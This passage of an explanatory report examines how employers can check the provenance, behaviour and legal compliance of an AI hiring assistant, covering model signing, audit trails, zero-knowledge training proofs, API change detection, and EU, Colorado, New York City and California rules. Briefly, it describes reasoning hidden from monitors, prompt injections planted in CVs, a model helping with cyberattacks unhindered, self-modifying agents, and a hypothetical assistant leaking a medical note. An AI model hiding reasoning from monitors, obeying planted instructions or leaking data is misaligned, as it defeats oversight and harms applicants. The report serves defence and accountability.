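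This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra reveals less to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Internal monitors are therefore becoming more important, but they are not yet reliable enough to replace checks on text and actions, so a company that hosts a model has good reason to use both.

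### Released weights and the Kimi example

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can run the model without the developer's gates or internal monitors. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but that may not stop much. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. British and American government institutes tested its ability to help with cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models, but that it helped without objection and its safeguards didn't block the work.

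Moonshot tried a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks before the model could learn from it. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed this material from the text for mid-training (a stage after the first round of training) and from the tasks for reinforcement learning, but kept general programming.

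Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the model with a similar version that it had trained without these measures. That version scored 90.5% on a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The failure rate doubled to 19%. No deployer could have run this comparison, because it required training two versions of the model.

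The reduction is built into the weights, so a user can't switch it off as they could an outside filter. But a model that scores 81% is still a capable tool for an attacker, and K3.1 Pro did better on the test than the model before it. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from programming skill, since someone who understands how software works can often find its weaknesses. A person with enough data and computing power could also fine-tune the model on the kind of material that Moonshot removed.

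Removing one kind of training material doesn't protect a model against other problems. In Gray Swan's tests, prompt injections succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, says that anyone who hosts an open-weight model will want to know that it has reasonable alignment built in. An employer that ran its hiring assistant on K3.1 Pro would have to assume that a CV with hidden instructions could take control of the assistant, and limit its tools and permissions.

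## Bringing evidence about training to the point of use

An employer that can't inspect a model's training can still require evidence about that training before the hiring assistant runs. An admission check is a gate that enforces this requirement once, at startup. It checks the identity of the model or agent and the documents that come with it, and blocks anything that fails from starting. Because the check doesn't inspect the training itself, its value depends on what the evidence covers and who produced it.

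### From hash to decision

Suppose the employer runs the hiring assistant on an open-weight model. When it approves the model, it registers a hash of the files, the developer's public key and a list of required documents. Each time the assistant starts, the gate then works through four steps:

1. It computes the hash of the model's files and compares it with the registered one.
2. It verifies the developer's signature with the public key.
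3. It looks for the required documents, such as a model card and a bias test, and checks that they refer to this hash and haven't expired.
4. It starts the assistant if everything passes. Otherwise it refuses and alerts someone.

The third step is easy to do badly. A gate that only checks for a file called "bias test" would accept last year's report on a different model. No gate of this kind can determine whether the test was any good, so a person has to read the report before the employer registers it.

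Kaptein and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole agent. The organisation registers the agent's purpose, owner, risk class and tools, along with a hash of its definition. If anyone rewrites a sentence of the prompt, the hash changes, and the gate blocks the agent until someone registers the new version. This can expose an agent that has modified itself or a recruiter who has quietly edited the instructions. But *Auditable Agents* points out that a check before deployment can inspect only code and configuration, and cannot show what the agent will do.

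Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a working version for Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across many machines. The tool runs a small verification program before the main program, which never starts if the model's signature fails the check. The tool was still at an early test stage when the description was written. It checks only programs that carry a certain label, so a team that forgets the label can start an unverified model.

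The evidence that a gate might require differs a good deal in what it can establish:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What stays unknown about the hiring assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model signature | Who published the files, and that they haven't changed since | What the model learned |
| Datasheet | A dataset's origin and known gaps, according to its maker | Whether the developer trained on exactly that data |
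| Model card | The developer's intended uses and test results | Whether the results hold with this employer's prompt |
| Public summary of training content | The main sources of data | How often group B appears, and in what roles |
| Component list | The models, datasets and software that the supplier declares | Whether the list is complete |
| Outside bias audit | Selection rates for one version and one set of applicants | Rates for any other version or applicants |

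### What a signature covers

A large model comes as many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing standard in which one signature covers a list of every file's hash, including those of the weights and the configuration. If someone swaps a single file, verification fails.

NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue, and IBM gives users the commands to verify its Granite models. Deployers are further behind. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), enforcing signature verification when a server downloads a model is still manual work.

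Many deployers also alter a model before they run it. Quantization, for example, stores the weights with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This changes the weight files, so the publisher's signature no longer matches them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this problem a "verifiability gap". The employer can sign the quantized copy, but that signature shows only that the employer made it. The employer should also repeat its bias tests, because small rounding errors could move a borderline applicant from "interview" to "reject".

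A valid signature shows that the employer has the model the developer released. The developer would have signed the files the same way if the training text was skewed towards group A or if someone had poisoned it. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add information about training data to the signed package. The signature would then show who made a statement about the data, but the statement could still be wrong.

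### Documents about the training data

Datasheets and model cards are the usual places for such statements. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls them snapshots, because they describe a dataset or model at one moment and are often compiled by hand. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face declared their training datasets. Most of those models are obscure uploads (fewer than 8% had a single "like"), so the figure may not apply to the models that employers use.

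EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary names the main datasets and websites but doesn't list every document. An employer might learn from it that a developer used text from a large job site, but not how many of the senior engineers on that site belonged to group B.

A component list, or AI bill of materials, puts such information in a form that software can read, so a gate can check individual fields. It should check each one it needs. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that many lists on Hugging Face had the required structure and named the model but left out details such as training data and limitations. An employer can't easily fill the gaps itself. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes a trial at a multinational software company in which automatic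 searches of public sources could complete only 40% of the fields for other companies' models.

Developers often have good reasons not to release training data, including privacy. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) therefore recommends that the bill of materials contain a cryptographic link to the dataset instead of the data. An auditor who later gains access can confirm that the dataset is the one the developer declared, but the link doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on it.

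### A clean audit and an 8-point gap

An outside bias audit is the most useful item on the list for the hiring assistant because it measures behaviour directly, but it can still mislead. Suppose the assistant selects 40% of applicants from well-known universities and 20% of all other applicants, regardless of group. If 30% of each group in the auditor's sample went to a well-known university, the assistant selects 26% of both groups and the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity.

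At the employer, half of group A went to a well-known university, but only a tenth of group B did. The same assistant selects 30% of group A and 22% of group B. The auditor made no mistake, and the model, prompt and signature are unchanged. An admission check that required an independent audit would have let the assistant start.

The employer can reduce this risk by asking the auditor to use the employer's own past applicants, or at least by comparing the auditor's sample with them. It should also treat the audit as expired when the model's hash changes, since a new model may have a different bias.

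### A trail from training to deployment

Ojewale and colleagues propose replacing the snapshots with a continuous record. Their audit trail runs from the collection of training data through fine-tuning, testing, deployment and later incidents, and a hash chain exposes changes to the record. Software writes the technical entries, such as the registration of a dataset or a change of prompt. People add approvals, waivers and formal statements, each with a name, a reason and any limits. Entries use the same identifiers for models, datasets and deployments, so an auditor can find every entry about one model.

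For the hiring assistant, the trail might show that a vendor registered a set of old hiring decisions in February and fine-tuned the model on it. A manager then waived a missing bias test until June, and the employer deployed the assistant in March. A model card might omit the waiver. A gate could also act on the trail directly. For high-risk systems, Ojewale and colleagues suggest a rule that blocks any deployment without a matching approval in the record.

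Vendors will rarely hand over the whole trail, but they can publish a signed pointer to an entry, with a few details such as the model version and file hashes. The employer can then check that its model matches the vendor's record without reading the confidential parts.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small software library to show that this is practical. A programmer adds a short piece of code to a training script, and the library records the settings, the test results, and when training starts and ends. The library covers only part of the design. The trail records the order of events but not their causes. It could show that the gap appeared after the vendor added the old hiring decisions, but someone would have to retrain the model without those decisions to find out whether they caused it.

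### Cryptographic proof of training

A developer could, in principle, prove how it trained a model by using a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that a computation was correct without seeing the private data used in it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a protocol in which the developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its dataset, which fixes the data without disclosing it. The developer then proves that a declared training procedure, applied to that dataset and a named starting model, produced the final weights.

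The proof is slow to produce because it has to cover every step of training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several systems, one of which, Kaizen, needs almost 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles models a thousand times larger by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged.

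| System | What one proof covers | Weights in the model | Proving time | Extra time for commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | 218 seconds |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds | 156–554 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of a finished model | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | 138–206 seconds, mostly once per model |

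Checking a zkLoRA proof takes less than four seconds, so the developer does nearly all the work. For the slowest model that Liao and colleagues tested, each step took about 800 seconds in total. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples, one per step, would take about 93 days on a single graphics processor. Initial training uses far more text, and none of these systems comes close to covering it.

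Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a model's test score instead of its training. The auditor chooses a measure, and the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor reveals the test data only after this commitment, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer then runs the test and proves that the committed model produced the reported score. The measure can be a gap between two groups, so an auditor could send matched CVs with different names and get a trustworthy result without receiving the weights.

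They estimate that each proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, based on adding up measurements of the separate parts rather than timing a complete run. Each proof covers about 400 words, which is shorter than many CVs. At that rate, a test on 1,000 short CVs would take about a day and a half. As with any other audit, the result would apply only to those CVs and that model.

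Even a complete proof of training wouldn't show that the data were suitable. If a developer trained a model on biased hiring decisions exactly as it declared, the proof would still be valid.

### When the deployer can't hash the weights

When an employer uses a model through an API, its gate can hash the agent's definition. But the definition identifies the model only by name, so the supplier can change the model behind that name without changing the hash.

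The supplier could sign its answers, as *AEX* (2026) proposes. Some suppliers already sign parts of their output. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's interface attaches signatures to Gemini 3's tool calls and can reject the next request if one is missing. These signatures let the supplier confirm that nobody has tampered with the exchange, but an outsider can't use them to verify which model produced the output. A zero-knowledge proof for every answer would be stronger evidence, but it would be slow to produce. Liao and colleagues cite a time of just under 25 seconds for GPT-2, which has only 117 million weights.

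The employer can instead test for changes from outside. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses "border inputs", on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first words. With randomness set to its minimum, a model usually starts its answer to a given input with the same word every time. On border inputs the first word varies, and a tiny change in the weights is enough to break the tie. The test records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then asks for three more to each at every later check. If the model were unchanged and the tie even, all three answers to an input would start with the same word a quarter of the time, and this would happen on all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks.

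Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One supplier's records confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Checking every hour would cost about 52 cents a year per service. The study used cheap services, so the rate of change may be lower at the leading developers. About a fifth of the services in a wider search had no usable border inputs. An alarm also doesn't show what changed. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to one Claude model and went unnoticed for weeks.

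Some sellers never supply the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 services from three unofficial resellers by comparing their answers with the known response patterns of different models, and eleven failed. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84%, while the resellers' versions scored about 37%. An employer with a direct contract faces much less risk of this, but even a service that passes the test may switch models the following week.

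A supplier that substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test in which the auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely each of the supplier's answers would be from that copy. The test allows for differences in settings, then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a substitute, it caught the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time and wrongly flagged honest suppliers in at most 6.9% of trials. It works only for open-weight models, because the auditor needs the copy. In one setting it never detected substitution by the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests. Missing that substitution is a problem for an employer, because two neighbouring releases can write alike and still treat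 applicants differently.

A dishonest supplier might also recognise test requests and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends tests that look like normal traffic, which for the hiring assistant would mean ordinary CVs. If a test suggests that the model has changed, the employer should treat the admission check as expired. It can pause the assistant, ask the supplier what happened, and repeat the paired CV tests before the assistant makes more decisions.

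## Legal duties of developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk AI system between the provider that supplies it and the deployer that uses it. High-risk systems include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The Act will require vendors of such software to give employers some information about how they trained it, which they might not otherwise disclose. Gates and logs can help meet some of the Act's duties, but not the duty to examine training data for bias.

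### When the duties start

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a group of systems that, as the National Law Review notes, includes AI used in employment. The rules were postponed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Kaptein and colleagues and TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* both give the original date, which is no longer current.

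A system on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk requirements until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies of the same type and model. A vendor that launches a hiring assistant in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers without meeting those requirements. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. An assistant built on a language model seldom stays the same for long, but the regulation does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

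The duties of companies that develop general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### Who counts as the provider

An employer that buys a finished hiring agent is normally the deployer, and the vendor is the provider. An employer that builds its own assistant, using either a model accessed through an API or an open-weight model, is both. The company that trained the underlying model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of organisation: those that supply the base model, those that fine-tune it, those that build it into a product and those that use the product. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's roles suggest.

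Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that uses a general office assistant to draft letters takes on a provider's duties if it starts using the assistant to rank job applicants, even though another company trained the system.

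The original provider must normally supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. But it has none of these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence to that effect in the office assistant's terms could leave the employer with a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to perform them.

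A gate can help here by blocking requests to rank or reject applicants on any system the employer hasn't approved for hiring. But a gate could also cause the problem if it counts as a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A fairness shield that overturns the vendor's recommendations might qualify, so an employer should ask the vendor about this before switching one on.

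| Duty | Who bears it | What a runtime layer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Examine training data for bias (Article 10) | Provider | Neither perform it nor show compliance |
| Build in automatic logging (12) | Provider | Perform it |
| Keep logs for at least six months (19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Perform it |
| Make human oversight possible (14) | Provider | Perform part of it, by pausing and stopping the system |
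| Appoint competent people to oversee the system (26) | Deployer | Help show compliance, by recording who decided what |
| Share information along the supply chain (25) | Original provider or model supplier | Neither |
| Use relevant and representative input data (26) | Deployer, for input it controls | Perform part of it, by blocking unsuitable input |
| Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use (26) | Deployer | Perform most of the monitoring and the suspension |
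| Publish a summary of training content (53) | Developer of the general-purpose model | Neither, though an admission check can require one |

### Training data and bias

Article 10 is the part of the Act that bears most directly on the cause of the hiring assistant's 8-point gap. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, the provider must keep track of where its data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. It must examine the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

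The data must also suit the setting in which people will use the system. A vendor that tests its assistant only on applicants unlike its customers' applicants may not meet this requirement.

A gate comes too late to do any of this work. A log of live decisions can reveal a gap and so give a regulator reason to investigate. But even if it reveals no gap, it can't show that the provider examined the data, because the provider may have been lucky.

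Article 10's reach is less clear when the vendor has built its assistant on another company's model. The full requirements apply to systems that use "techniques involving the training of AI models with data". For other systems, they apply only to the data used for testing. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on old hiring decisions plainly has to examine those decisions. A vendor that only writes a prompt around a finished model has trained nothing, so it might argue that only its test data matter. A regulator might reply that the assistant still depends on a trained model. If the vendor is right, nobody has an Article 10 duty over the web text from which the model learned to associate senior engineers with group A, because a general-purpose model is not itself a high-risk system.

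Providers of hiring systems assess their own systems before selling them. The Act requires assessment by an independent body only for some other high-risk systems. Regulators can investigate later and can access the training data where they need it, but employers have no such power.

### What the model's developer must share

The Act gives vendors two ways to get information about a model's training. The first is the documentation that Article 53 requires from developers of general-purpose models. According to the AI Governance Handbook's *EU AI Act*, these developers must maintain technical documentation, follow EU copyright law and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. The summary doesn't have to describe biases in the data. Developers of most open-weight models are exempt from the documentation duty but must still publish the summary.

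The other route is Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The July regulation added AI models to the supplies this rule covers and made breaches punishable by fines. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

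The article doesn't list what the supplier has to hand over. A small vendor could ask a leading AI developer for bias tests broken down by occupation and receive only a link to a model card. The EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but nobody has to use them.

The rule exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models, even those with open weights. An employer that builds a hiring system on downloaded weights is therefore supposed to have a written agreement with the model's developer, which may not know that the employer exists. The model's licence might serve as the agreement if it came with enough information.

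### Logs and human oversight

Logging is the duty a runtime layer performs best. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor how the system works. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. For hiring systems, the provider decides which events are relevant, so a log that omits applicants' groups could meet the requirement while leaving the gap between those groups undetectable.

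Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. This minimum is short for detecting bias. An employer that receives 200 applications from each group in a year, and deletes everything after six months, never has more than about 100 per group to compare, which is too few to detect an 8-point gap reliably. The employer could keep running totals for longer without keeping the applications.

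Under Article 14, the provider has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, override its output and stop it. A gate can supply the pause and the stop button. The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Anthropic's experiment with approval requests suggests that a button doesn't give them that awareness.

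The deployer then has to appoint people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A log can show that recruiter 17 approved a rejection at 10:02, and perhaps that the approval took two seconds, but not that the recruiter was competent to judge the application. The gap appears only in the totals, so effective oversight of a hiring system probably has to include someone who looks at them.

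### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and, where it controls the input data, to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty might apply to the employer that guided its assistant with staff profiles drawn mostly from group A. A gate could block those profiles only after a person had recognised the problem.

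The employer must also monitor the system. If the employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the regulator without undue delay, and suspend use. A monitor can send an alert and a gate can stop the assistant within seconds, but someone still has to decide whether an 8-point gap is a risk of this kind.

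The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system, and must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using such a system at the workplace. Software can easily add the applicant notice to every acknowledgement email. The Act also requires some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. This applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers, so most private employers don't have to do it.

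Article 26 does not expressly require an employer to compare selection rates between groups. The employer must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, which must describe its performance for particular groups "when appropriate". If the instructions call for a monthly comparison by group, the employer has to follow them. If they don't, an employer that never compares the rates may never have the "reason to consider" that would oblige it to suspend the assistant, while a more careful employer that does compare them would. Equality law still applies to both employers, but this is a weak incentive to compare rates.

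### Permission to measure

Until July 2026, the European Union's AI Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a special legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends that basis to deployers, on the ground that their actions can also cause bias, but does not require them to look for it. The article is already in force, more than a year before the high-risk duties begin.

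The processing is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The employer must restrict access to the data, pseudonymise them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must not pass them to other parties. Sex and age are not special categories of data, so an employer can compare men with women under ordinary data protection rules.

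These conditions fit a one-off check more easily than a permanent fairness monitor. A vendor that runs the monitor on its own servers could be one of the "other parties" that must not receive the labels. An employer that runs the monitor itself could delete each applicant's label after using it to update the totals. A shield needs the label before each decision takes effect. Altering decisions by ethnicity also raises equality-law problems that Article 4a doesn't remove.

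### The claim that runtime controls satisfy the Act

Companies that sell runtime controls have an interest in presenting them as a way to comply with the law. Kaptein and colleagues, two of whom work for such a company, match the parts of their gate to Articles 9, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, but don't discuss Article 10. Their boldest claim is that fixed policy functions and a log of policy versions satisfy Article 9's requirement for documented, repeatable risk management, because anyone can reproduce a past decision.

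Article 9 requires much more than repeatable decisions. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A gate is one of those controls, so adding one doesn't excuse a provider from first reducing risks through design. The provider must also test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

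Kaptein and colleagues propose a risk budget, B, as a continuous version of Article 9. The gate adds up the violation scores from the last step of each task across all the organisation's agents. The total is the expected number of tasks that break a policy at any moment, and the organisation keeps it below B, which might be set at 0.1. But under the policies they describe, a biased rejection adds no more to the total than a fair one, so the employer could stay well within its budget whether the gap between groups was 8 points or 80. A policy on group rates would be worth adding, but the provider would still have to examine its data.

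The other claims vary in strength:

| Article | What the gate contributes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | A record of actions, policy versions and decisions | Choosing events that reveal the relevant risks |
| 13 and 16, information and provider's duties | Refuses an agent with no stated purpose, risk class or owner | Measuring accuracy and performance by group, and writing the instructions |
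| 14, human oversight | Pauses an action until a person decides | Competent people with time to judge |
| 15, accuracy and security | Stops some harmful actions that planted instructions cause | Accuracy itself, and protection against poisoned training data |

Article 11 also limits how far runtime logs can help with compliance, because the provider must write the technical documentation before the system goes on the market, when no log of customers' use exists. Articles 9 to 15 mostly concern the provider's work, but the organisation that runs the gate is often the deployer. If an employer deploys a vendor's system, even an excellent gate run by the employer doesn't fulfil the vendor's duties.

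Kaptein and colleagues describe their framework as a means of applying the Act, whose interpretation is still unsettled, and say they lack the calibration data needed for credible compliance claims. They also warn that sending every action to a human reviewer would meet the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. TechTarget is more careful, describing log entries as support for Article 12 and leaving risk classification, rights assessments and oversight to people. It does not include examining training data among these human tasks, although it mentions data governance as one of the Act's requirements.

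For some harms, runtime controls can do much more to meet legal duties. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system isn't meant to create such images but foreseeably could, its provider needs reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Union's July regulation lists runtime guardrails and content filters as examples, along with data cleaning and training a model to refuse. A filter can often recognise a forbidden image from the image alone, which isn't true of a biased rejection.

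### Guidance on agents

Non-binding guidance can help an employer design its gates, but it can't create the missing legal duties. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which six national cyber agencies published in May 2026, doesn't legally require a developer to disclose training data or an employer to measure a gap. NIST, the US standards agency, is working on how organisations can identify agents, authorise their actions and trace those actions to a responsible person. That would help an auditor establish that hiring assistant 2.4 rejected applicant 5310 on behalf of recruiter 17, but it wouldn't show what the assistant's model learned in training.

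### Colorado, New York City and California

American rules on hiring software focus more on employers and results than on training data. Colorado came closest to the EU's approach with a 2024 act on high-risk AI, but replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, so neither law is in force as of December 2026.

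Colorado's new AI law dropped the 2024 act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Discrimination remains illegal under other laws. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new law as focused on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. A runtime layer can send notices, keep records and route a decision to a reviewer, so it can meet a larger share of the requirements under this law than under the EU's.

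New York City instead requires employers to measure results. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer publishes a summary and notifies candidates. The employer's logs can supply most of the figures, but it can't audit itself, whereas a provider of hiring software in the EU can assess its own compliance.

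The city's law sets no pass mark, so the hiring assistant, with an impact ratio of 0.73, could comply as long as the employer published the result. The auditor doesn't have to examine training data, and may in some circumstances use records from other employers, whose applicants may be quite different. The rules cover only tools that carry decisive weight, such as those whose score counts for more than any other factor. An employer whose recruiters approve every rejection might conclude that the rules don't cover its tool.

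Few employers appear to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

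California applies its existing discrimination law to automated decisions. Civil Rights Council regulations, in force since October 2025, make clear that an employer can be liable for discrimination through software, and that a vendor that screens applicants on the employer's behalf can count as an employer too. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to give notice of automated hiring decisions.

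The employment regulations come closer to covering training data than New York's law does. Employers must keep data from automated decisions for four years, eight times the EU minimum, including data used to customise a system for a particular employer. If a vendor fine-tuned the assistant on the employer's old hiring decisions, those records should still exist when an applicant complains. That expectation does not extend to the underlying model's general training data, which nobody collected for this employer.

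California doesn't require a bias audit, but evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or a defence. So are the quality of the tests, how recent they were and how the employer responded to the results. A fairness monitor could therefore help an employer that found the 8-point gap and changed its procedure, but it would hurt one that found the gap in March and was still using the same assistant in December.

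## Establishing responsibility after harm

When the hiring assistant harms someone, one organisation may have been able to prevent the harm, another may hold the evidence of how it happened, and a third may have to pay for it. A rejected applicant knows little about any of them. The log is the natural place to start investigating, but how much it helps depends on what went wrong.

### A leaked medical note

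Suppose the assistant reads an applicant's medical note and pastes it into an email to an outside recruitment agency, and the employer has set no gate on outgoing email. *Auditable Agents* describes a similar case, in which an agent reads customer records and sends an email on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have.

A good log records that the assistant read the note at 9:40 and sent the email at 9:42, along with the email's recipient and full text. The mail server's log confirms that the email went out. Together the logs prove the leak, but not the absence of a gate, because an empty "gate decision" field could also mean that a gate ran and failed to record its decision. To find out whether there was a gate, the auditor needs the configuration in force that day. The employer has it if it runs the assistant's software,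 and the vendor may have it if the employer bought a finished agent.

The employer could have prevented the leak with one rule. Even if the vendor's product had no place for a gate, the employer could have restricted the assistant's email account to the addresses of current applicants. The vendor could have sold the product with outside email switched off. It is harder to establish why the model included the note. The prompt may have been ambiguous, a CV may have contained planted instructions, or training may have made the model prone to this kind of error. The employer doesn't need to know the cause to prevent a repeat, because a gate that detected the note would block the email in all three cases.

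Tsai argues that without explicit bans for a task, nobody can decide objectively whether an agent committed a violation, and the investigation becomes an argument about intentions. Tsai proposes a record for each task that lists the material the model received, the bans in force and a hash of the output. If an agent disclosed medical notes that no ban covered, this record would quickly show the gap. But the disclosure would still clearly be a violation, because data protection law restricts sharing health data whether or not the employer wrote a rule about it, so the missing ban would count against the employer.

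### A rule about career breaks

In another case, the employer adds a rule in ordinary code that rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. The rule rejects 100 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 300 of the 1,000 in group B. The assistant then selects 30% of the remaining applicants in each group, or 270 from group A and 210 from group B, so the groups' overall selection rates differ by 6 percentage points.

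In this case, an auditor can prove nearly everything from the log. It records the version of the rule, so the auditor can identify the 400 applicants whom the rule rejected, switch the rule off and give their applications to the assistant. If the assistant also selects 30% of them, each group ends up with 300 selections, and the rule accounts for the whole gap between the groups.

The auditor also needs the applicants' group labels and evidence of who wrote the rule and why, since some jobs may justify the rule. The employer has the emails and meeting notes that would explain the decision, and probably any group labels that exist. The employer could also have prevented the harm by testing the rule on last year's applications before using it.

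### A gap that came from training

The original 8-point gap came from the model's training data. With group labels, the employer can use the log to prove that the gap exists, but not that training caused it. Before attributing the gap to training, the employer has to rule out its own prompt, documents and selection rule, and run paired CV tests.

These tests require the model version that made the decisions. If the employer used it through an API and the supplier has since withdrawn it, nobody outside the supplier can repeat the tests. As soon as a complaint arrives, an employer should ask its supplier to preserve that version.

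Even good tests show only that the model treats the groups differently, not why. The developer holds the training data, the human ratings and any saved versions from earlier stages of training. A vendor that fine-tuned the model holds the data it used. The employer usually needs a contract, a regulator or a court to get any of this.

If the employer had compared selection rates after 470 applicants from each group, it would probably have found the gap and could have prevented part of the harm by pausing the assistant. By then, bias would already have denied group B about 38 of the 80 lost interviews, so a pause would have saved about 42. Preventing the first 38 losses would have required work before launch, such as better training by the developer, or paired tests by the vendor or the employer.

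### Two causes at once

Suppose instead that the vendor's model scores group B slightly too low, and the employer interviews only applicants with the very highest scores, which makes small differences matter more. An auditor runs the same applications through four combinations:

| | Employer's strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model | 8-point gap | 2-point gap |
| Model with the bias removed | 1-point gap | No gap |

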